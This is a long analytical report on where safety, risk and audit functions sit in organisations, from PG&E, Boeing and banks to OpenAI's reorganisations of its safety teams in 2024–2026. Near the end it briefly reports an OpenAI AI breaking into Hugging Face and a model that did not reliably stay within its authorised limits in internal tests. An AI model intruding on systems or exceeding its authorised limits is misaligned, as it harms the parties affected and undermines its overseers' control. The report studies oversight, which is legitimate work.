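In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. From 2012 one PG&E senior vice-president was responsible for both safety and "shared services", the support work common to its business units. California's utilities commission had the consulting firm NorthStar assess PG&E's safety culture, and NorthStar reported in 2017.

NorthStar accepted that PG&E was committed to safety, but found that this had not produced a consistent programme across the company. It also found that results varied between lines of business and with changes of leader. The central safety office served every line of business, so, as with BP's refineries, its position cannot explain these differences, though a weak office may have allowed them to persist.

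The commission ordered PG&E to adopt NorthStar's recommendations in November 2018. That same month, one of the company's power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. When it left bankruptcy in 2020, its plans included a chief safety officer and a chief risk officer who would both report to the chief executive. The company also replaced most of its board, and the commission supervised it more closely, so nobody could credit later improvements to the new reporting lines alone.

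### Boeing's engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the business leaders of each aircraft programme and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, Boeing announced that all its engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a product safety organisation with a reporting line to a new safety committee of the board.

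Some Boeing employees also act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. They check designs and finished aircraft against the FAA's rules, but Boeing pays them, so they need protection from managers who want an aircraft approved. In a 2016 internal survey that a House of Representatives committee later made public, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

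Congress ordered a review in 2020, and the FAA convened an expert panel that reported in February 2024. The panel examined the Boeing employees who act for the FAA, not every engineer who moved in 2019. It concluded that Boeing's changes to how it managed these employees had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determined who would be furloughed. For this group, the panel distinguished authority from protection against retaliation more clearly than most reviews do. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

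In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly over an alleged incident of the kind the panel had warned about. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these representatives to approve a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply with the rules. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, at least four years after Boeing announced the new reporting lines. Later that month the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for new aircraft. A single allegation does not show how common such pressure is. Comparing answers to the same survey questions from before and after 2019 would be a better measure.

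### When support changed

| Organisation and date | Old position | New position | Change in support | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro, 2007 | Quality assurance inside the safety department | Quality assurance outside it | Lost engineering and audit expertise | Federal Transit Administration, 2010 |
| Metro, from 2010 | Acting safety chief under the general manager | Permanent chief under the general manager, with a board safety committee | Staff nearly doubled | NTSB, 2010 and 2015 |
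| Department of Energy, 2006 | Separate safety office under a Senate-confirmed head | Merged safety and security office under a career official | Lost more than 20 expert posts to the program offices | GAO, 2008 |
| PG&E, 2020 | Corporate safety below the chief executive, for some years combined with shared services | Chief safety officer under the chief executive | Higher rank, with no clear way to separate its effect from other reforms | NorthStar in 2017, before the change |
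| Boeing, 2019 | Engineers under aircraft programme leaders | Engineers under the chief engineer | Less interference with employees who act for the FAA, but incomplete protection of their pay and jobs | FAA expert panel, 2024 |

The clearest losses at Metro and the Department of Energy came from the reorganisations themselves, which transferred expert staff out of the safety offices. It is harder to tell whether other support for those offices then declined. The Federal Transit Administration described staff cuts and reorganisations at Metro over the same five years, but its audit did not give yearly staff numbers that might show which came first.

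The Department of Energy's independent office had lost its site staff and its part in safety-basis reviews years before the 2006 merger. The merger continued that decline, so weakening management support could plausibly have led to the merger rather than resulted from it.

Metro in 2009 is the clearest example of a safety office that had high rank but lacked resources. Its safety chief reported to the general manager, but analyst posts were empty and the operating departments did not regularly send the office information. NASA's safety office had a similar problem after Challenger. Boeing's engineers gained a more independent reporting line, but those who act for the FAA were still vulnerable to pressure through their pay.

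Metro added staff after 2010, while its safety chief kept the same direct line to the general manager. This suggests that the extra support came from something other than a higher position, most likely the pressure that followed the Fort Totten collision. PG&E and Boeing also raised or separated their safety functions after fatal accidents and under regulatory scrutiny. These cases therefore can't show how moving a safety office up would affect support for it at a company that had not just had a disaster.

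Reorganising also takes time away from safety work, even when the new position is better. Jacobson and Nartker (2014) reported in *DOE Safety and Security Reorg. Slowing Down Enforcement Actions, Official Says* that Glenn Podonsky, who became head of the Department of Energy's new inspection and enforcement office that year, had acknowledged that setting it up was slowing investigations already under way. Reviewers who assess a move in its first few months could mistake this temporary delay for a lasting loss of support. At Metro, with six reorganisations in about five years, the department may never have had time to recover from one before the next began.

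## Statistics, experiments and surveys on risk, audit and safety staff

The people who reviewed Metro and the Department of Energy had no similar organisation to compare them with. Statistical studies compare dozens of organisations, but each chose its own reporting line, for reasons researchers can only partly observe. In an experiment, the researcher decides who reports to whom, but the company is invented. Much of the statistical work concerns banks, which publish a good deal about their senior managers and all went through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

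### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

A chief risk officer runs a bank's risk function, or second line. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether banks performed better in the crisis when this officer reported to the board. They took the reporting lines from documents that American banks filed for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. They could find enough detail about risk staff at only 85 of the 372 banks in their sample, mostly large ones.

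The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. Aebi and colleagues say that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

The researchers measured performance mainly by the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. An investment in the average bank among the 85 lost about 26% of its value over that period. After adjusting for size, capital, loans, ownership and other characteristics, they estimated that, compared with banks in neither group, returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board and 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, was about 10 points higher over 2007 and 2008 combined with a line to the board and 17 points lower with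 a line to the chief executive.

These are huge differences to attribute to a reporting line, and the estimates are imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points for reporting to the board, and of almost zero to 55 points for reporting to the chief executive. Each estimate is also based on only a few banks. If one of the seven had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have fallen by ten.

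The study also helps separate the effect of independence from that of rank. Banks whose risk officer belonged to the top management team (the executive board) did no better than others. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive were on that team, as were five of the seven who reported to the board. The two groups therefore had similar rank, but their banks had opposite results.

The results suggest that a risk committee helps only if it spends time on risk. In the main analysis, having a committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, and each additional meeting per year with a return 5 points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet more than six times a year for its bank to do as well as one without a committee, but the average committee met about four times. Some banks may have set up a committee mainly to look careful.

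Aebi and colleagues conclude that the chief executive and the chief risk officer should have equal rank and ideally both report to the board. Some of their other results give reason to doubt that reporting to the board always helps. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors who had worked in finance, did no better in the crisis and in some analyses did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks to increase shareholders' wealth, and that these risks turned out badly. A risk officer reporting to such a board would have been warning the same people who wanted the bank to take those risks.

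### Rank, pay and losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which appeared in a journal the following year, studied 72 American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, over about 15 years. They combined six facts about each company into an index of the strength of its risk function:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
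- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

None of the index's six measures records whom the risk officer reported to, so the index covers rank, pay and the board's attention, but not independence.

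The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the sample it was 4.7%. When a company's own index rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical amount, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower, which would take 4.7% down to 4.1%. When different companies were compared, the same difference in the index went with tail risk only about 5% lower. Companies with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis.

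It is less clear how the risk officers achieved this, if they did. They may have kept their companies away from risky mortgage securities. Companies with a high index held fewer of these securities in a first analysis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest companies.

The pay figures are also rough. American companies have to disclose pay for only their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was among those five in about a fifth of the yearly observations. Otherwise, the researchers generally assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. If a company had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. They argue that these assumptions overstate how important some risk officers were, which makes a link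 between the index and risk harder to find.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested the risk officer's pay and board oversight separately. Higher pay was associated with higher profits in the crisis, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight. When they followed the same companies over the longer period, neither pay nor oversight was significantly related to tail risk by itself. A bank therefore could not tell from these results whether to promote its risk officer, pay her more or have its board committee meet more often.

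Loan defaults reflect the decisions of risk staff more directly than share prices do. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) examined lenders that made subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and sold them to investors. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Keys and colleagues found that stronger risk management departments partly made up for this. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, who cite the study, Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by his share of the pay of the five highest-paid executives, and lenders with powerful risk managers had lower default rates. But elsewhere in their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli describe this pay share as a measure of the chief financial officer's power, which would make the finding much weaker evidence about risk staff.

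### Caution as a common cause

A cautious bank may give its risk officer a high rank and also make fewer dangerous loans. It will then lose less in a crisis even if the risk officer never changes a decision. The reporting line has no effect in the invented figures below, where cautious banks lose 20% and bold banks lose 40% whoever their risk officers report to.

| Risk officer reports to | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Average loss |
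|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Somebody else | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Comparing average losses alone would wrongly suggest that a reporting line to the board lowers a bank's losses by eight points. Comparing cautious banks only with each other removes this error, but annual reports don't identify which banks are cautious.

The bias can also go the other way. Ellul and Yerramilli point out that some banks may take large risks on purpose and build a strong risk function to manage them. In their data, companies with a high index had less capital, more bad loans and more short-term borrowing than companies with a low one. A simple comparison could therefore make an effective risk officer appear to have no effect.

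They tested which pattern was more common by looking at how companies reacted to the 1998 Russian financial crisis, in which many banks lost heavily. A bank that fits its controls to its risks should strengthen those controls after such a shock. Instead, the companies with the largest falls in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade than others of similar size, and did not strengthen them any faster. This looks like a lasting habit of caution or boldness, which makes the problem of a common cause more serious.

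Aebi and colleagues deal with that problem only in part. They used reporting lines from 2006, which the losses of 2007 and 2008 cannot have caused. They also adjusted for capital and other financial characteristics and, in one analysis, for each bank's share performance in 1998, probably the closest measure in their data of its lasting appetite for risk. The estimates for the reporting lines became slightly larger. But any caution that these measures miss could still explain the result. They acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that changes a bank's reporting line without affecting its losses in any other way.

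Ellul and Yerramilli can rule out more alternative explanations because their many years of data let them compare each company with itself at other times. This removes the effect of any caution that stays constant, but not of caution that changes, as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same month. They therefore predicted the strength of each company's risk function from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank that became more cautious in 2006 cannot have influenced what its peers did in 1999, and stronger risk functions were still linked to lower tail risk. However, companies of similar size share regulators and lines of business, which may affect tail risk directly.

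The link also held in a further analysis that accounted for each company's earlier tail risk. The check on that analysis's assumptions gave a p-value of 1, which can mean that a model has too many instruments for the check to detect a fault. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong risk functions restrain risk and that changing attitudes affect both the strength of the function and the level of risk, but they say the two explanations are very difficult to separate. They claim only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole link.

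Keys and colleagues used a difference in how easily lenders could sell their loans, which they considered plausibly outside the lenders' control. This strengthens their conclusions about selling loans but does not explain why some lenders had stronger risk departments than others. The lenders' own caution could still account for the findings about risk departments.

Regulatory pressure can help show whether governance affects results, because banks do not choose it. *Risk governance* examined American bank holding companies after regulators had intervened to raise standards. It found that companies whose boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed significantly better, and it also linked these practices to tail risk. However, more careful companies may have adopted the practices sooner or more thoroughly, and the findings concern board practices rather than a risk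 officer's reporting line.

### Who gets the money inside a company

None of these bank studies measured the risk function's budget. Companies seldom publish how they divide money internally, and *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of chief financial officers at 115 firms, describes direct knowledge of the process as rather limited.

Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010), in *Opening the Black Box*, obtained five years of internal accounts from a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. Over that time, 43 managers ran its 20 business units in five divisions. All had the same formal rank, but some were much better connected than others. The researchers rated their power in six ways. One rating covered how long a manager had worked at the firm and whether he had once worked in the same unit as a future member of the executive board. Another covered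 how closely he resembled the chief executive in language, country of residence, university and subject studied.

Powerful managers might simply run the units with the best prospects. To allow for this, Glaser and colleagues studied eight occasions when headquarters sold stakes in other, largely unrelated companies. The units had submitted their budgets without knowing about the proceeds, which averaged about two and a half times the conglomerate's yearly capital spending. In those quarters, the units' investment rose by about 40% on average. The more powerful managers increased theirs about 40% more than their less powerful colleagues did.

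The company's procedures help to explain how powerful managers benefited when cash came in. Units negotiated their budgets in formal rounds from January until October or November. In 83% of cases they asked for more than they later spent, and powerful managers padded their budgets no more than others did. Once the budget was approved, each large project still needed separate approval, which was quicker and left more room for favours. A manager with unspent room in his budget and friends at headquarters was therefore well placed to get some of the new cash. The published version of the study, *Opening the black box* (2013), reports that the powerful managers invested too much and that their units performed worse afterwards.

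This fits Salancik and Pfeffer's finding that powerful university departments received more money, and it is better evidence about cause because the windfalls were unrelated to the units' own work. It also shows that people of equal rank can receive very different resources. It is therefore useful to compare a safety function's actual spending with its budget, especially when the organisation has money to spare. If the drone company sold a building for $10 million, engineering might get new test rigs within a month while the safety team's request waited for next year's budget round, and neither team's approved budget for the year would change.

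The comparison is limited because Glaser and colleagues studied one company and measured investment, whereas a safety team mostly needs people and access. They also left out a service unit because it made no investments, and a safety team is probably more like that unit than like a factory.

### Internal auditors and the audit committee

Internal auditors are closer to safety staff, since their job is to check other people's work. They usually deal with both managers and the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and controls. In *Factors Associated with U.S. Public Companies' Investment in Internal Auditing* (2005), Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan found that internal audit budgets were larger at companies where the audit committee reviewed them, even after accounting for company size, debt and industry.

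This is one of the few results that directly relate board oversight to the budget of a checking function. But the study compared companies at a single point in time, so a common cause could explain the result, as in the bank studies. A company that takes auditing seriously may both spend more on it and ask its directors to review the budget. Ruling this out would require data on companies whose committees began reviewing the budget for some outside reason, covering their spending in the years before and after.

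In *Serving Two Masters* (2010), Abbott, Parker and Peters assessed whether the audit committee or management had more say over internal audit by looking at whom the auditors reported to, who could dismiss their head and who controlled their budget. Where the committee had more say, the auditors spent more of their budget on checking internal controls. Managers may prefer auditors to look for savings, while American directors had a strong legal reason to care about controls after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

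A change of manager can therefore alter a team's work without altering its size. If the drone company's safety team moved to engineering, it might keep all twelve people and the same budget but spend more of the week helping designs pass tests and less looking for hazards that no test covers. A staff count would not show this change, but timesheets or a list of completed projects probably would.

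### When independence makes people guarded

In *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (2010), Norman, Rose and Rose ran an experiment to test whether a reporting line changes what auditors are willing to write. They asked experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a hypothetical case. Some auditors were to report to the audit committee and others to management, and the level of risk in the case also varied. Because the researchers set the reporting line, having a more cautious employer could not explain the difference between the groups.

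Auditors saw more danger to themselves in reporting a high risk to the audit committee than in reporting it to management, and those who reported to the committee gave lower assessments of the risk. This contradicts the usual argument for independence, which implies that auditors will be franker with the committee.

A plausible reason is that a report to the committee has larger consequences. If an auditor tells a manager that a sales office looks suspicious, the two of them can look into it quietly. If she tells the directors, they may demand an investigation and ask the chief executive why he had not told them, and she still has to work with him the next day. She may still depend on managers in her everyday work as much as she did before her formal reporting line changed.

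This complicates the case for a direct line because it affects warnings before any intermediary can filter them. In the earlier example, 64% of warnings got through two intermediaries, and 80% would reach the board through only one. But if the safety staff hold back or tone down a quarter of their serious warnings because the board will see them, only 60% would arrive intact, slightly fewer than through the longer line.

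The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the lower risk assessments were less accurate. Auditors who reported to management may have exaggerated the risk because doing so had few consequences for them. The participants also judged a case on paper, with no real working relationships at stake. The finding suggests that an organisation which lets staff report to the board should protect those who do, for instance by giving the board a say in their pay and dismissal. It could also make these reports routine, so that sending one is no longer an accusation. The finding does not favour putting auditors under management, because a manager can still ignore a frank report.

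### The safety officer's status

Research on safety staff relies more on opinion. In *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), the psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how much safety matters in their organisation. His survey of workers at 20 factories in Israel covered eight dimensions of this climate, including the status of the safety officer, the status of the safety committee, management's attitude to safety and the effect of safe behaviour on promotion. Experienced inspectors tended to give higher ratings to the safety programmes of factories with a better climate.

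Status in this sense is different from reporting level. Workers on a factory floor may not know whom the safety officer reports to, but they notice whether a foreman stops a machine when she asks. Zohar's questions therefore come close to measuring her authority as other people experience it, but they cannot show where it comes from. A high position might give her that status, or managers who already care about safety might back her whatever her position. An organisation could learn more by asking the same questions before and after it changes the safety team's reporting line, and by asking both the team and the staff it checks.

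In *Bureaucracy, Influence and Beliefs* (2017), Provan, Dekker and Rae reviewed research on the role of safety professionals. They grouped the factors that shape the role into institutional (such as the organisation's structure and rules), relational (such as dealings with managers) and individual (such as the professional's own beliefs). These broadly match Balu's findings at Australian resources companies. Although a review of this kind can identify what matters to safety staff, it cannot measure how much influence a team would gain by ranking one level higher.

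### How close the evidence comes to management support

| Study | What the researchers measured | Bearing on management support |
|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | Banks' share returns and profits | None measured directly, apart from how often risk committees met |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Share-price falls, bad loans, profits and returns | Risk officers' rank and pay and the board's attention, mostly treated as causes |
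| Keys and colleagues | Loan quality | Strength of risk departments, treated as a cause |
| Glaser and colleagues | Planned and actual investment | Resources, but for business units |
| Carcello and colleagues | Internal audit budgets | Resources |
| Abbott and colleagues | How auditors divided their budget | The use of resources |
| Norman and colleagues | Auditors' judgements of fraud risk | Protection, as auditors perceived it |
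| Zohar | Workers' opinions | Attention and authority, as workers perceived them |

The budget studies come closest to measuring management support. Carcello and colleagues measured the right kind of resource for the right kind of staff, while Glaser and colleagues used a better design for finding a cause. The bank studies measure something less directly related to support, because a risk officer who gets everything she asks for may still misjudge the housing market, and one whom everybody ignores may work at a bank that happens to hold few mortgages.

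Ellul and Yerramilli's data also provide some direct evidence on support, if the risk officer's rank and pay are treated as an outcome. In 1994, 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. This officer was among the five highest-paid executives at 11% of the companies in 1994 and at 44% in 2009. The index made its largest yearly jump in 2000, after the losses of 1998 and a 1999 law that let banks enter new kinds of business. Companies with more independent directors had stronger risk functions, and those with long-serving chief executives had weaker ones. These are associations too, but they suggest that outside events, directors and chief executives influence how much rank and pay a risk officer gets.

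Companies with a strong risk function had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years, so investors seem to have given chief executives little encouragement to support the risk officer in good times. However, these companies' profits were somewhat higher in ordinary years as well, which counts against the suggestion by Aebi and colleagues that strong risk management may reduce a bank's performance when markets are calm.

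AI developers have an incentive problem similar to the one Ellul and Yerramilli describe in banks. A trader earns a bonus this year from a risk that may cause a loss much later, and a product manager can get credit for a launch long before anyone discovers a flaw in the model. In both cases, the people who take the risk understand the details better than most of the directors who oversee them.

Bank risk management differs greatly from AI safety work, however. A bank can estimate losses from records of past loans, and it can express many of its risks in money and set a limit on them. An AI evaluation team often has to judge a kind of harm that has not happened yet, so its managers can dispute the size of the danger as well as what to do about it. Bank shareholders also bear a good part of the losses, which gives directors their own reason to listen to a risk officer. If the harm from an AI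 model falls mainly on outsiders, reporting to the board may help a safety team less than it helped the risk officers at those seven banks.

The jobs also differ. A bank's risk officer mostly reviews loans and trades that other people propose. Safety researchers at an AI developer may design the tests, build the safeguards and advise on whether to release the model. The bank studies are most relevant to the advice on release, where somebody has to say no to a colleague with a target to meet. They offer little guidance on where in the organization to place researchers who need daily access to the model and the people training it.

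## Safety and evaluation teams moved at AI developers and in government

Between May 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety work at least six times. Outsiders know about these moves mostly from journalists, departing employees and short company statements, which usually name the new manager but seldom mention staff numbers or computing power. Late in 2026, Anthropic moved more than a hundred people into safety and security work, and the US government's AI evaluators acquired an informal duty to report to the White House.

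### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and pledged it a fifth of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was a co-founder of the company and so unusually senior for a team head.

The pledge was somewhat imprecise. Fortune (2024) described it as 20% of OpenAI's existing computing resources, while Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* described it as 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The difference matters because OpenAI was adding computers quickly. If its capacity grew from 100 units at the time of the pledge to 200 units a year later, 20% would be 20 units of the original capacity but 40 units of the new capacity.

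| What the pledge might mean | Units due after one year | Share of capacity by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original capacity, available at once | 20 | 10% |
| 20% of the original capacity, reached in equal steps over four years | 5 | 2.5% |
| 20% of whatever capacity OpenAI has | 40 | 20% |

A team with ten units of computing power would have twice what it was owed if OpenAI meant to reach the pledged amount in equal steps, but only a quarter of what it was owed if the pledge also covered new computers.

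The newsletter Obsolete cites a report in Fortune that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Neither account gives the number of computing hours the team received, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its researchers into the wider research organisation. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Leike blamed a decline in safety culture over the preceding years. If he was right that the team was short of computing power, the reorganisation cannot have caused the shortage, because it existed while Superalignment was still a separate team with a co-founder at its head.

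Some safety specialists thought it had been a mistake to separate the team from other researchers, and several told The Information that doing so could create an us-versus-them dynamic. Critics replied that the new structure seemed to concentrate more power under Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Staff numbers also fell that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He described a steady trickle of people "individually giving up". His count covers months before and after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, so it doesn't show how many people left because of that decision. He presumably relied on former colleagues for the later figure, since he had already left.

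### Teams that lost their leaders

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI divided up the team. According to Fortune (2024), part of its work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. A chief economist may have suited the staff who studied AI's economic effects better than their previous manager. But OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to studying whether the company was ready for AGI. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, which suggests that even before the reorganisation he was dissatisfied with the support he got.

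OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, changed leaders twice in less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare.

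An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under one committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, and had spread Preparedness work over several teams. In assessing which safeguards a model needed, the committee could combine findings that no single team would see together. However, it advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision, so the change did not by itself give anyone stop authority.

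The committee's leadership rotates every year, which the spokesperson said balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. A chair may therefore soon work again for managers whose launches she has questioned. The Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, kept its director for at least eight years.

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called its practices rigorous and suggested that the description was unfair. Evaluation teams need time because some dangerous abilities appear only after testers have tried many ways of drawing them out. Nobody has shown that the reorganisation shortened the tests. Competition could explain both the reorganisation and the shorter tests, since a company in a hurry may want quicker tests and fewer people to consult.

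In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. Gizmodo describes it as apparently the successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Someone who looked only at titles could have counted this as a promotion, although he had lost his team. By July he had told colleagues that he was leaving.

Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended when their leaders resigned. A company may dissolve a team because it has nobody suitable to lead it, or a leader may resign because the company has already stopped supporting the team. Leike's complaints fit the second explanation for Superalignment. There is too little public information to tell which explanation applies to AGI Readiness.

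### The merger of July 2026

*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in WIRED on 10 July, made public the memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the merger of safety with research. The departure of Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, followed the reorganisation. According to The Next Web, his work included the Preparedness evaluations, so the merger affected the people who tested for dangerous capabilities as well as those who trained models to behave.

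OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that week. Zeff reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Such a problem is an equally good argument for embedding and for independence. Misaligned behaviour arises in training, and only the people who run the training can remove it there. But somebody also has to decide whether to release a model with the problem, and after the merger the safety head would take any disagreement about that to a research vice-president.

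The research vice-president, Mia Glaese, was already head of alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. She knew the subject far better than the drone company's head of engineering knows flight safety. That should help her understand a warning, but whether she can act on it depends partly on how OpenAI judges her, which is not in any of the published accounts. If her pay and standing depend mainly on how quickly research produces new models, the safety teams have no independent reporting line, but if safety counts equally, her also being head of alignment may give them some independence.

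The merger may also have changed less than it seemed to. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Teams that already reported to research could not have lost much independence in the merger.

OpenAI has also folded other specialised teams into larger groups. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and put robotics research under Chen. Altman had told employees to give up "side quests" while the company prepared to go public. The July merger could therefore reflect a general preference for fewer separate teams rather than a loss of interest in safety. The policy can still harm safety work, because a safety team, unlike a robotics team, checks the work of the researchers it joins and can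 lose its independence in a merger.

### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the subjects it covered, including biological and cyber risks. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, before OpenAI had publicly disputed it.

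*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (TNW, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's response, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. The answer depends on facts that neither account provides. If Jain sets the goals, pay and budgets of the research leaders and their staff, OpenAI has kept the team and divided it by subject. If the staff answer to managers elsewhere and only send Jain their results, the Financial Times's word is closer to the truth. The phrase "reporting to" supports OpenAI's version, while "within existing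 teams" supports the newspaper's. Both could be accurate if the leaders report to Jain but their staff do not.

Someone has to look for dangers that cross subjects. For example, a model might be unable to design a dangerous virus but able to break into a laboratory's computers and copy the design of one. The biology evaluators would find nothing alarming in its biology, and the cyber evaluators might rate the break-in as ordinary theft. Jain could put the two results together herself, but she also has to run the rest of safety.

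One undisputed change is that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, no longer leads it. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had noted only weeks earlier that the company still had a head of Preparedness. OpenAI spread the work out in 2025, hired someone to lead it in early 2026 and gave him another task by August, which left even a good arrangement little time to show results.

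TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and no published account compares the evaluators' staff numbers or computing power before and after July. The argument that OpenAI cut its support for this work and the company's argument that it did not therefore both rest on the change in structure.

### What happened afterwards

Supporters of embedding expect safety staff to influence models and launches earlier, while critics expect them to have less power to delay a release. OpenAI then had several months of incidents and delays that seem relevant to both predictions.

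On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The detection came only days after WIRED reported the merger. In so few days, a new reporting line could hardly have changed how OpenAI isolated the systems it was testing, so the attack is poor evidence against embedding. If anything, it reflects on OpenAI's previous arrangements.

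The attack also confounds the later evidence. An attack of this kind would have made most companies more cautious, regardless of their reporting structure. OpenAI made its two changes to safety within about three weeks, and the attack fell between them. Anything the company did differently in August could be due to the merger, the change in Preparedness or, most plausibly, the attack.

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

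These delays are evidence that a safety team under research can still slow the company down, but they do not show that the merger helped. TNW points out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision to pause in early August. If the safety staff proposed the pause from inside research and won the argument there, embedding them worked as Chen had said it would. If Altman ordered it after calls from legislators, the pause shows that outside pressure can slow the company down.

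News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence for embedding in this sequence, because researchers close to the model raised a problem and the company gave up a planned launch.

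The evidence would be stronger if the reports said whether those researchers belonged to the safety teams and whom they had to convince. Also, the critics' prediction was about leverage in general, and one launch isn't enough to test it. Public reports include the model that OpenAI held back but leave out any that safety staff wanted to hold back and could not.

David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety systems team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October and published an essay in The Atlantic. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared, and wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports.

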